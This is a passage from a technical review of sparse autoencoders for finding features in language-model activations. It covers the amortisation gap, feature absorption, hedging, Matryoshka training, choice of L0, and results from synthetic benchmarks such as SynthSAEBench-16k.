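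A linear reading takes much less computation than basis pursuit but needs more dimensions. If it reads feature *i* along a fixed direction *b*ᵢ, every other active feature *j* adds interference of *c*ⱼ(*b*ᵢ · *d*ⱼ). If each of these dot products can be as large as μ and the coefficients are at most 1, *k* active features can add up to an error of *k*μ. To keep the error below ε, μ must be at most ε/*k*. The largest overlap between random directions shrinks only as the inverse square root of the number of dimensions, so this takes on the order of *k*² log(*N*)/ε² dimensions. Basis pursuit needs fewer because it fits all features together. If feature 1 already accounts for the part of the activation that lies along feature 2, the fit doesn't need feature 2.

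Better reading directions can't remove the near-quadratic dependence on *k*. Garg and colleagues show this in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* by putting all the products *b*ᵢ · *d*ⱼ into an *N* × *N* table. The diagonal entries must be close to 1 so that each feature can be read, and a table with such a diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. But the rank can't exceed the number of dimensions, so if there are too few dimensions, some reading direction has sizeable overlaps with at least 2*k* other features. At least *k* of these overlaps have the same sign, and a sample that contains those *k* features has an error above the limit. Adding a bias and a ReLU doesn't help, because they can't reverse the order of the scores, and in the worst case a sample without the feature scores higher than a sample with it.

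For *N* = 16,384 features, *k*² log *N* is about six times as large as *k* log(*N*/*k*) when *k* = 5 and 46 times as large when *k* = 30. Both expressions omit constants, so these ratios show how quickly the gap grows with *k*, not how many dimensions a real system would need.

The worst case may also be rare, since the overlaps between random directions mostly cancel. In the Conjecture team's data, reading a feature along its true direction would give a typical error of about 0.08, while the average coefficient is 0.5. A linear reading would therefore detect features in this data reasonably well, except when they fire weakly.

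A feature's reading direction can also be very different from its writing direction. Garg and colleagues start with a set of nearly perpendicular directions. They add one shared vector to all of them to get the writing directions, and another to get the reading directions. If the two shared vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to all the original directions, the reading directions still detect the features. But the writing directions can be almost parallel to one another and almost perpendicular to the reading directions. Limiting the lengths of both kinds of direction rules this out. The possible difference between reading and writing directions is a reason to compare the true directions with an autoencoder's decoder rather than its encoder, since only the decoder's columns have the same role as the true directions.

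### The amortisation gap

Basis pursuit solves a new optimisation problem for every activation, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns one formula and applies it to all of them. Statisticians call this amortised inference, because the computation used for training is spread over all later uses. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's coefficients and the best sparse coefficients that an unrestricted search could find. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return the best coefficients for every activation.

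*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an encoder made of one linear map and a ReLU can't close the amortisation gap when features outnumber dimensions and at least two features can be active at once. The argument, leaving out biases, has four steps.

1. Give the encoder *N* samples with one active feature each, and write its scores before the ReLU in a table with one row per sample and one column per latent. The diagonal must contain the true coefficients. All other entries must be zero or negative, so that the ReLU removes them.
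2. Activate features 1 and 2 together. The scores are linear, so latent 1's score is its old value plus whatever feature 2 contributes. The correct answer for feature 1 hasn't changed, so this contribution must be exactly zero.
3. The same holds for every pair of features. The table is therefore zero everywhere except on the diagonal, and its rank is *N*.
4. The encoder computed the table from activations with only *M* dimensions, so the rank is at most *M*. Since *M* is smaller than *N*, this is a contradiction.

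The earlier triangle of three features in a plane fails in this way. When one feature fires alone, it gives the other two negative scores, which the ReLU removes. But if one of those two also fires, the negative contribution can cancel its positive score.

The theorem concerns exact recovery of every combination and does not estimate the size of the gap, so it is consistent with older proofs that ReLU autoencoders recover sparse coefficients. O'Neill and colleagues explain that those proofs assume the encoder starts close to the true directions and the coefficients are drawn at random, and that they allow a small chance of failure. The theorem also does not cover encoders that have several layers or refine their answer step by step.

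To measure the gap, the researchers generated eight-dimensional data from 16 features, with exactly three features active in each sample. They compared the autoencoder's encoder with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which adds a hidden layer, and with two methods that optimise each sample's coefficients separately. One of these methods used the directions that a sparse autoencoder had learned, and the other, sparse coding, learned its own. The main score was an MCC computed on coefficients, which is the average absolute correlation between each feature's true coefficients and the values of its matched latent.

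In the first test, even with the true coefficients as training targets, the simple encoder scored about 0.1 lower than the widest MLP. The gap was slightly larger on a dataset with 200 dimensions and 1,000 features, 20 of them active at once. When the methods were given the true directions instead, an MLP scored nearly 10% higher than the simple encoder, and optimising each sample separately did best. In the last test, each method had to learn both directions and coefficients. Sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the others on coefficients. On directions, sparse coding and the MLP each scored about 10% higher than the autoencoder.

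These comparisons probably overstate the disadvantage of a simple encoder in ordinary use. The last test used only about 1,000 training samples. The paper also describes the coefficients as draws from a standard normal distribution, which makes half of them negative, and a ReLU can't output a negative value. Even a ReLU latent that matched every positive coefficient exactly would have a correlation of only 0.73 with its feature. Sparse coding, as the paper defines it, allows negative values, so part of its lead may come from that difference. The same difference can't explain the MLP's lead if the MLP also ended in a ReLU. The paper did not test newer designs such as TopK and JumpReLU.

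### The first recovery experiment

The original test of sparse autoencoders on known features came before these results. In Conjecture's 2022 *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge trained a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty on their synthetic data. They had doubted that it would work, because an autoencoder might reconstruct the data well using directions unrelated to the true feature directions.

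With one latent for each of the 512 features, the autoencoder recovered the directions over a wide range of penalties, from about 0.03 to 0.3. Below this range, it used too many latents per sample and reconstructed the data well but learned the wrong directions. Above it, too few latents fired. The team measured recovery by MMCS. Random latents would have scored about 0.19 here, so a score near 1 can't be due to chance.

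The number of latents mattered less. With the penalty fixed at 0.1, the autoencoder recovered almost all the features with anywhere from 512 to 4,096 latents, or one to eight times the number of features. MMCS fell slowly as the dictionary grew. Extra latents can't lower MMCS by themselves, so the larger autoencoders must have learned slightly worse directions. The team found that larger dictionaries needed larger penalties, which would explain the decline at a fixed penalty. Experimenters therefore have to search over both settings together.

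The data were favourable in two respects. First, each feature fired in about 1% of samples on average, and the firings were independent, although the generator was meant to correlate them. The features that fired together therefore changed from sample to sample, as they must for sparsity to identify the true directions. Second, interference was low. Reading coefficients linearly along the true directions gave a typical error of about 14% of the typical size of an active coefficient, compared with about 50% in the small dataset of O'Neill and colleagues and 31% in their large one. This may be why the same kind of encoder looked so much better in the 2022 experiment. That experiment also scored only the directions, which can be learned correctly even when the encoder gets some coefficients wrong.

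### Choosing the settings without the answer

Nobody can compute MMCS with the true features of a real model, so Conjecture looked for signs of good settings that don't require knowing those features.

- **Dead latents:** these almost never appeared when there were no more latents than true features. They appeared when the penalty was too high or the dictionary too large. The largest dictionary and penalty that produced no dead latents fell within the range where recovery was best.
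- **Sticky losses:** as the penalty increased, the reconstruction error stayed roughly constant over a range and then jumped. The L1 term also had a flat stretch before it dropped to zero. Recovery was high where the two flat stretches coincided. This helped to choose the penalty but was harder to use for the dictionary size.
- **Agreement between dictionaries:** the team trained autoencoders of different sizes and computed MMCS between the smaller and the larger dictionaries. Two dictionaries that are large enough should both contain the true features and therefore agree. One that is too small should learn mixtures of features, or only the most common ones, and agree less.

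The third sign is useful because separate runs are unlikely to agree on a wrong dictionary when there are many wrong ones and only one right one. This reasoning fails if the training objective favours a particular wrong dictionary, since separate runs would then agree on it.

The team's code was proprietary, so a second group rewrote the toy experiment with some help from Sharkey and released its own version. This group reproduced the plots of feature recovery, dead latents and agreement between dictionaries. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai also replicated the experiment, so the result for synthetic data is well supported, although the same method gave less clear results on a small language model.

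### Composed features in a very small model

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) reported what looked like the opposite result. Each sample in its data represented an object with one of two shapes and one of two colours. A small ReLU network compressed these four features into two dimensions, where it stored the shapes as opposite directions on one axis and the colours as opposite directions on the other.

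The autoencoders trained on this network mostly learned the diagonals between the axes. Each diagonal stands for a combination such as "red circle", which the researchers call a composed feature. They tried a range of learning rates and penalties, but none fixed this. When the shape and colour always had equal strength, only one of five runs at a representative setting found even one original feature. When the two strengths varied independently, nearly all runs learned clean diagonals. The researchers also tried penalising the cosines between latents, as Demian Till had proposed. This was unlikely to work here, because the angles between the four diagonals are the same as those between the four original directions.

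In the comments, one reader argued that the autoencoder had succeeded, because its training data contained no information about the axes that the experimenters had chosen. Another argued that the data favoured the diagonals, because their L1 penalty is lower. To reconstruct a sample with shape strength *x* and colour strength *y* perfectly, the latent values must add up to *x* + *y* with the original directions, but only to √2 times the larger of *x* and *y* with the diagonals. For strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average sums are as follows.

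| Samples | Original directions | Diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour, equal strength | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Shape and colour, independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 75% with only a shape or a colour, the rest with both | 0.63 | 0.77 |

An autoencoder that learns the diagonals in the first two datasets is therefore doing what its loss trains it to do. Evan Anders accepted the criticism of the first dataset and agreed that its true features were not the ones he had intended.

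Both comments need some correction. The second reader also called the diagonals the principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, but these data vary equally in every direction. Only the argument about the penalty explains the result. The first reader's claim is wrong for independent strengths. Those samples fill a square whose sides are parallel to the chosen axes, and the two coordinates are statistically independent only along those axes, so a method that looked for independent components could find them. A preference for sparsity favors other directions because features that fire in half of all samples aren't sparse. Conjecture's agreement test would not have revealed the problem, since nearly all runs settled on the same diagonals.

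The results on the third dataset are harder to explain. By the same calculation, the original directions have a lower loss once more than about 22% of samples contain only a shape or a colour. At 75%, more of the best runs found the original features, but many runs still didn't. Training must often have stopped at a solution worse than the best one, unless effects that the calculation ignores, such as shrinkage, gave the original directions a higher loss. Till had noticed that few runs reached the best solution even in the first dataset, and suspected that training easily gets stuck with so few dimensions.

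The exchange shows that the composed features in the first two datasets are not evidence against recovery from sparse data. Anders and colleagues themselves expected the effect to fade with more shapes and colours. With ten of each, there are 20 features but 100 combinations. Each feature then fires in 10% of samples, while each combination occurs in 1%.

Anders raised a case that neither experiment had tested, in which a few features in a large dataset nearly always fire together. If an autoencoder failed to separate those features, an average over all features, such as MMCS, would barely change. For example, if it merged five of Conjecture's 512 features with others, lowering their best cosines from 1 to 0.71, MMCS would drop by only 0.003.

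## What goes wrong when features are nested or correlated, or the sparsity is set wrongly?

Conjecture's features fired independently, each could have its own latent, and the team searched for a good sparsity penalty. Without these conditions, three failures appear. If one feature implies another, an autoencoder with enough latents tends to learn a latent for the general feature that fails to fire in some cases where that feature is present, which is called feature absorption. If the autoencoder has too few latents, it mixes related features into one latent, which is called feature hedging. If too few or too many latents can fire at once, it can mix features even when it has a latent for each. Longer training doesn't fix these failures, because some wrong dictionary has a loss as low as the true dictionary's, or lower.

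### Absorption

Suppose that a general (parent) feature fires in 30% of samples, and a specific (child) feature fires in 10%, always together with the parent. Their directions *d*₁ and *d*₂ are perpendicular, and each coefficient is 1 when its feature fires. An autoencoder with the true directions uses one latent for samples with only the parent and two for samples with both, so its L0 is 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4. Another autoencoder points its second latent along *d*₁ + *d*₂ and keeps the first latent silent when the child is present. It uses at most one latent per sample, so its L0 is 0.3. Both reconstruct the data perfectly, so the sparsity term gives the second autoencoder a lower loss, even though one of its directions is wrong.

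Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, gave this failure its name and proved that an L1 penalty rewards every step towards it. They describe the degree of absorption by a number δ between 0 and 1. The encoder reads the parent along *d*₁ − δ*d*₂ and the child along *d*₂. The decoder writes *d*₁ for the parent latent and *d*₂ + δ*d*₁ for the child latent. When both features are present, the parent latent has the value 1 − δ and the child latent supplies the missing δ*d*₁, so the reconstruction is perfect for every δ. If *p*₁₁ is the share of samples with both features and *p*₁₀ the share with only the parent, the latents' values add up on average to

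$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

In the example above, this is 0.4 − 0.1δ. The penalty falls all the way from the true solution to full absorption, so gradient descent has a downhill path.

The formula slightly exaggerates the benefit, because it lets the child latent's decoder column grow longer as δ rises. If all columns must have length 1, the child latent's value has to rise to √(1 + δ²) instead. The penalty still falls:

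| δ | Parent latent, both present | Child latent | Average L1 | L0 | Cosine of child latent with child feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.12 | 0.36 | 0.4 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.41 | 0.34 | 0.3 | 0.71 |

Explained variance is 1 in every row, so reconstruction can't be used to detect the problem. Even at full absorption, the parent latent has exactly the right decoder direction and never fires without its feature. The problem shows up only in its recall, which is 0.2/0.3 = 0.67.

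An absorbing dictionary arguably isn't wrong if the parent and child features always have a coefficient of 1 when active. Two mutually exclusive features, "parent without child" and "parent with child", would then produce exactly the same samples and describe them more sparsely. This argument is weaker when the parent's strength varies independently of the child's, because no single direction can then reproduce all the samples that contain both.

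Chanin and colleagues trained an L1 autoencoder with four latents on 100 million samples built from four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. Feature 0 fired in 25% of samples and the others in 5% each. When all four fired independently, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly. When feature 1 could fire only together with feature 0, the latent for feature 1 combined both features' directions. The latent for feature 0 did not fire when feature 1 was present, so it missed a fifth of feature 0's firings. The latents for features 2 and 3 remained correct.

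Varying the strength of feature 0, the parent, weakened the absorption without removing it. With both features at strength 1, the parent latent was 0.22 and the child latent was 1.27, which match the table's formulas for δ = 0.78. When the parent's strength fell to 0.90, its latent fell to 0.12, and at 0.75 it was zero. The child latent now supplies a fixed amount of the parent's direction and the parent latent adds the rest, which Chanin and colleagues call partial absorption. Latents can't be negative, so nothing can subtract the surplus when the parent is weaker than that fixed amount. Full absorption would therefore add reconstruction error. A weaker form of absorption also appeared when 5% of the child's firings occurred without the parent, so absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy.

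Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK autoencoder, which has no sparsity penalty. Training probably still favors absorption there because the number of active latents is fixed, so silencing the parent latent frees a place for another feature.

### "Starts with S" in a language model

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models using the first letter, a general property whose true value they knew for every token. Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, so being the word "short" and starting with S form a strict hierarchy. They prompted Gemma 2 2B with examples of words and their first letters, and trained linear probes to read the letter from the word's activation. They compared the probes with latents from Gemma Scope, a set of open autoencoders from Google DeepMind with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each. For each letter, they took the latent whose encoder row was closest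 to the probe. No autoencoder matched the probes' average F1.

One latent seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A latent that responds to variants of "short" fired instead. Its cosine similarity with the probe for S was only 0.12, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly on this word as the first latent usually does, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

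An intervention confirmed that the model relied on this contribution. Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other latent did. After the experimenters removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, setting that latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. This result also answers much of the objection above, at least for this word. The general direction exists in the model and is used to spell "short", but the latent that seems to represent it does not activate.

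To measure how common this is, Chanin and colleagues first find all latents that together track a letter. There may be several because a general latent sometimes splits cleanly, for example into one for capital L and one for lowercase l. They don't count such splitting as a failure, since both latents remain easy to understand. They then collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of these latents. A word counts as absorbed if removing one other latent has a much larger effect than removing any of the rest, and that latent has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe correctly classifies as starting with the letter.

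Every autoencoder they tested showed some absorption, including ones they trained on two other small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The absorption rate rose with the number of latents and fell as L0 increased. They chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, so the exact rate means little. It's probably too low, because it leaves out partial absorption and absorption spread across several latents. They measured it only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because in later layers the model has already copied the letter to another token and removing a latent has little effect. Spelling is an unusually clean hierarchy, so these results don't show how often absorption affects concepts with less clear hierarchies.

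### Hedging

Absorption gets worse as autoencoders get wider, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that narrow autoencoders fail in a different way.

Consider an autoencoder with one latent and no offset, and two perpendicular features with coefficients of 1. The first fires in 20% of samples and the second in half of those. A faithful latent would point along the first feature and ignore the second. If the latent instead points at an angle θ from the first feature towards the second, the best it can do is project each sample onto its direction. The expected squared error is then

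$$0.3 - 0.1\cos^2\theta - 0.1\,(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2$$

where 0.3 is the average squared length of a sample. The faithful latent has θ = 0 and an error of 0.1. The minimum is at θ = 31.7°, where the latent's direction is (0.85, 0.53) and the error is 0.038. Mixing in the second feature thus removes 62% of the error, because a poor reconstruction of both features costs less than a perfect reconstruction of one.

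The sparsity term does little to prevent this mixing. The second feature never fires alone, so the mixed latent fires on exactly the same samples as the faithful one. Chanin and colleagues calculated the loss for a similar pair of features and found that its minimum lay between the two directions, with or without an L1 penalty.

They also trained autoencoders with a single latent on two features in 50 dimensions. The first feature fired in 25% of samples, and they varied how the second depended on it.

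| Chance that feature 2 fires with / without feature 1 | What the latent learned |
|---|---|
| 20% / 20% (independent) | Feature 1 only |
| 20% / 0% (nested) | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2 |
| 20% / 10% (positive correlation) | The same with a weak L1 penalty; feature 1 only with a strong one |
| 10% / 20% (negative correlation) | Feature 1 minus some of feature 2 |

In the nested case, the latent's cosine with feature 2 was about a quarter of its cosine with feature 1. Repeating the calculation above with these probabilities gives a ratio of 0.24.

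The result for independent features depends on the autoencoder's offset. In this experiment, the offset pointed along feature 2 with a length of 0.2, that feature's average coefficient. Once the offset supplies this average, tilting the latent towards feature 2 helps only if the two features rise and fall together. Without an offset, the same calculation gives a mixture even for independent features. Because the offset supplies the average of everything that no latent tracks, it is also a mixture.

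A stronger penalty helped only with the positive correlation, because a latent that includes part of feature 2 also fires when feature 2 appears alone, which raises L0. With the negative correlation, the latent subtracts part of feature 2. This causes no additional firings, so a stronger penalty doesn't prevent it. With a second latent, the autoencoder learned both features exactly under either correlation, even with the weak penalty. For nested features, a second latent leads to absorption instead.

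Hedging and absorption also change the weights differently. Hedging adds the same mixture of features to a latent's encoder row and its decoder column. In absorption, the parent latent's encoder row gains a negative component of the child feature, while its decoder column stays correct.

### Hedging in language models

Nobody can observe the mixture directly in a real model, so Chanin and colleagues tested a prediction. If an old latent contains part of a feature that has no latent of its own, then adding a latent for that feature should pull this part out of the old one. They trained an autoencoder with *L* latents, added 64 new ones, and continued training. They also continued training a copy without the additions. For each old latent *i*, Δ*ᵢ* is the difference between its decoder columns in the two versions. The hedging degree is

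$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\big\|P_{\text{new}}\Delta_i\big\| - \big\|P_{\text{rand}}\Delta_i\big\|\Big)$$

where *P*_new projects a vector onto the space spanned by the new latents and *P*_rand onto the space spanned by 64 random ones. A positive value means that the old latents changed along the new directions more than chance would explain.

In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the hedging degree was highest in autoencoders with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as the number of latents increased but was still above zero at 65,536, the largest size tested. Width affected the hedging degree much more than L0 or the layer did. BatchTopK autoencoders had a higher degree than L1 autoencoders, perhaps because the L1 penalty suppresses mixtures of positively correlated features.

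In one case the researchers added a single latent, which came to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most in this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used to link style sheets and other files. One would expect hedging in a pair like this, where one latent is general and the other specific.

The hedging degree is indirect evidence of hedging, because a general latent that splits into two would probably also shift away from the new one, and some people would describe that as a change in level of detail rather than the removal of an error. But the hedging degree depends strongly on width, as expected if hedging is the cause. Chanin and colleagues consider it almost certain that language models have more features than any practical autoencoder has latents. If so, some hedging will remain at every practical size.

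### Matryoshka training

Matryoshka autoencoders were designed to reduce absorption, and they do, but they increase hedging in the general latents they are supposed to protect. Their smallest group of latents has to reconstruct the activation by itself, so it is a very narrow autoencoder and hedges as a result.

For nested features, the two errors have opposite signs in the encoder. Hedging adds a positive component of the child to the parent's row, and absorption adds a negative one. Chanin and colleagues therefore proposed to weight the groups so that the errors cancel:

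$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \beta_m\big(\|a-\hat a_m\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{S}_m\big) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here *â*ₘ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents. This is the usual Matryoshka loss when all the weights βₘ equal 1, and the ordinary autoencoder loss when every weight except the last is zero.

They tried this on a parent that fires in 25% of samples, with three children that each fire in 15% of the parent's samples. The inner group had one latent. When they ignored the inner group's loss, the parent latent showed absorption, and when only that loss shaped the latent, it showed hedging. With a weight of 0.25, the errors nearly cancelled and the autoencoder was almost perfect. This was an easy test because training started from the correct solution and the three children were equally frequent.

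When the children instead fired in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's samples, no single weight suited all of them. At the best value, 0.17, the parent latent still contained a little of the most frequent child and was slightly absorbed into the rarest. A separate weight for each latent might do better, but Chanin and colleagues left that for later work.

The Matryoshka autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B had five groups, the smallest with 128 latents and the largest with 32,768. Each group's weight was a fixed fraction of the next larger group's. With a fraction of about 0.75, which gives the smallest group a weight of 0.32, they beat both the ordinary and the standard Matryoshka autoencoder on classification from a few latents, feature splitting, and a test of whether removing a few latents damages only the intended concept. Their absorption scores also stayed good.

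In a fourth test, by contrast, higher fractions did better. This test measures whether removing a few latents can remove an unwanted concept, such as gender, from a classifier for professions. Chanin and colleagues expected it to agree with the test for removing intended concepts and couldn't fully explain the difference. So the best weights may depend on the test, and users of the method have another setting to tune.

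### Too few active latents

An autoencoder with a latent for each feature can also mix features if too few latents may fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso demonstrated this with five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each fired in 40% of samples, so the true L0 was 2. Feature 0 had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were otherwise uncorrelated. A BatchTopK autoencoder with its L0 also set to 2 learned all five features.

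Another sparse autoencoder started from the correct solution but moved away from it when trained with an L0 of 1.8. Its latents for features 1 to 4 each gained a positive component of feature 0 but no component of one another. With a correlation of −0.4, the component was negative, and with no correlation there was no mixing. The latents got worse quickly as L0 fell, and below 1.7, only 15% under the true value, they hardly resembled the features.

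More oddly, a latent can also contain negative components of other features. Most features of a text exclude many others, so in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's example, a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative component of Harry Potter. They suspect such mixtures also help explain why steering a model with latents often works poorly. Pushing along a mixed latent changes many features at once, perhaps in combinations the model never encounters.

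The cause is again the reconstruction error. Suppose that latent *i* fires and feature *j* is also present, but the sparsity limit keeps the latent for *j* from firing. The error then includes the whole of feature *j*. Tilting latent *i* towards feature *j* by a small amount ε recovers part of that feature. If *m*ᵢ and *m*ⱼ are the two coefficients, the squared error in such a sample falls by about 2ε*m*ᵢ*m*ⱼ. In all other samples, the error added by the tilt grows only with ε², so a small enough tilt always reduces the total error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this to prove that the true dictionary is not even a local minimum when L0 is too low. This explains how the wrong autoencoder described earlier could reconstruct the data better than the ground-truth SAE at the same L0.

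The proof doesn't fully match the experiments. It assumes an autoencoder without offsets and predicts a positive tilt whenever two features can occur together. But the trained autoencoders showed no mixing for uncorrelated features and a negative tilt for negatively correlated ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the negative tilt to the average of *m*ᵢ*m*ⱼ changing sign, but that average can't change sign because both coefficients are positive. The offset is a more likely explanation. As with hedging, it can supply the average of what the latents leave out, and a tilt then helps only to the extent that the features are correlated.

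Their smallest example shows how closely the three failures are related. Feature 1 fires alone in 40% of samples, both features fire in another 40%, and only one latent may fire per sample. The true directions give an error of 0.4. Mixing the features 60:40 in the first latent reduces it to about 0.15. This is the hedging calculation with all probabilities multiplied by four, so the best mixture is again (0.85, 0.53). But the second latent is useless here because the example fixes it at feature 2, which never fires alone. If it could move to the sum of the two features while the first latent stayed at feature 1, the result would be absorption, with zero error.

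### Too many active latents

An L0 above the true value causes a different problem. In the previous section's example, the directions of two perpendicular features could be rotated by 45 degrees without making the reconstruction worse, but the rotated dictionary needed more active latents. A low L0 rules out that dictionary. If L0 is high enough to allow the extra latents, the rotated dictionary does as well as the true one, and the loss does not favor the true one.

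In the dataset with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an autoencoder with an L0 of 18 learned some mixed latents and many correct ones. At an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong to some degree, and those for frequent features were especially bad.

Errors from a low L0 are also harder to undo than errors from a high one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders whose L0 moved gradually to 11 and then stayed there. The one that started at 20 learned the correct features, but the one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents at the end of training. Anyone who changes L0 during training should therefore start high and move down.

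JumpReLU autoencoders were less sensitive to the sparsity setting in this dataset, and their L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of penalties. Conjecture saw something similar in 2022, when the losses hardly changed over the range of penalties that worked.

### Choosing L0 for a real model

In a language model the true L0 is unknown, and reconstruction error can't reveal it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose to look at how much the latents overlap. If several latents have taken on the same correlated feature, they point in more similar directions than they should. The measure is the average absolute cosine over all pairs of the *L* decoder columns:

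$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{L(L-1)}\sum_{i<j}|w_i\cdot w_j|$$

If two latents each have a cosine of 0.3 with the same feature and are otherwise perpendicular, their cosine with each other is 0.09. Random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B have an average absolute cosine of 0.017, so shared components should be noticeable if enough latents have them.

To use the measure, one trains autoencoders at many values of L0 and looks for the lowest *c*_dec. With 50 features, the minimum was at the true L0 of 11. It stayed roughly there when the researchers squeezed the features into 40 dimensions, which made the features overlap. An autoencoder with only 25 latents should have an L0 of 7.6 if it ignores the 25 rarest features, and the minimum shifted to match. Hedging still left some mixing at that value.

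The results are less clear on language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. For Llama, *c*_dec had a clear minimum. For layer 5 of Gemma, it was nearly flat over a long range of L0, then rose steeply as L0 fell below that range. In both models, the steep rise began at an L0 of about 200. Classifiers that use only a few latents also did best at about this L0, on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks.

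In layer 12 of Gemma, the measure was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. Most open autoencoders the researchers surveyed have an L0 below 100, which is too sparse if the measure is right.

There are reasons for caution. In *A is for Absorption*, the Gemma Scope latents that best detected first letters came from autoencoders with an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. The autoencoders were different and the task was narrow, but the way of testing may also matter. The first-letter test scored a single latent, while the classifiers for layer 12 combined 16, so they would be less affected if a concept were spread over several latents. The measure also treats overlap as a sign of error. If the true features of related concepts overlap, as some of the evidence on word meanings suggests, the dictionary with the least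 overlap may not be the right one.

There also isn't necessarily one right L0, since MCC can stay high at values where F1 has already fallen, as described in the section on scoring. The first-letter latents showed a related tradeoff, with high precision and low recall at low L0 and the reverse at high L0. An L0 that works well for finding steering directions may therefore be too high for a reliable detector.

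Different latents may also need different sparsity settings. At an L0 of 750, most projections of the BatchTopK latents in layer 12 of Gemma onto activations were even closer to zero than at 200, which suggests less mixing, but a new group of very large projections also appeared. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that L0 was too high for some latents and still too low for others. JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent, which may be why it did much better than BatchTopK at high L0.

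The main drawback of the method is that it requires training a series of autoencoders for each layer. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried instead to adjust L0 automatically during a single run. This worked very well on synthetic data, but on language models it required so much tuning that it was of limited use. They recommend *c*_dec mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low, and as one signal among several where labelled tests exist. It is most valuable where there are no such tests, such as for models trained on biological or chemical data.

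The forum post *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes a remedy that adds together two reconstruction losses, one computed with a low L0 and one with a high L0, with a coefficient to balance them. The high-L0 loss discourages hedging, and the low-L0 loss rules out the degenerate solutions that a high L0 would otherwise allow. In a toy model, the autoencoder recovered the true features with a coefficient of 20, but some hedging remained with a smaller one. The method requires choosing two L0 values and a coefficient instead of a single L0. In the toy model, the coefficient could be checked against the known features, but this isn't possible in a language model, where the true features are unknown.

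## How well do current designs do on large synthetic datasets?

In two studies from 2026, current designs reconstructed large synthetic datasets fairly well but recovered the features unevenly. The best design differed between the studies. Matryoshka autoencoders came first in one. In the other they recovered almost no features, while TopK autoencoders found nearly every feature in the simplest dataset. The rankings are hard to compare directly because the studies used different data, numbers of latents and training settings.

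### A benchmark with nested and correlated features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's standard dataset, SynthSAEBench-16k, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 features active per sample. Of these features, 10,880 are arranged in 128 trees. Each parent has four mutually exclusive children, and the trees extend three levels below the root. The generator also adds weak correlations. Mean coefficients fall from 5 for the most frequent feature to 4 for the rarest. The average activation has a length of 28, which matches layer 10 of the small language model Pythia-160M.

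The autoencoders have 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because an autoencoder for a language model will probably always have fewer latents than the model has features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs on 200 million samples each, at values of L0 from 15 to 45, and repeated every run with five random seeds. For the L1 and JumpReLU autoencoders, a controller adjusted the sparsity penalty during training until L0 reached its target.

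The table gives Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's published scores at an L0 of 25, with F1 at an L0 of 20 for comparison. The 4,096 most frequent features have a true L0 of about 25.

| Design | MCC | F1 | F1 at L0 20 | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| BatchTopK | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| JumpReLU | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
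| L1 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.77 |

The standard deviation between seeds was below 0.01 for all of these scores, so chance doesn't explain the ranking. Matryoshka had the best directions and the most accurate firings, with F1 peaking at about 0.88. But its lead in MCC depends on L0, and at an L0 of 20 its MCC was 0.746, slightly below BatchTopK's 0.753. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the drop at low L0 to dead latents, which hardly ever fired. They reduced the number of dead latents with an auxiliary loss that trains those in each nested group on that group's reconstruction error, but some remained.

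F1 is much more sensitive to L0 than MCC is. When L0 rose from 20 to 25, BatchTopK's F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.73, while its MCC changed by 0.005.

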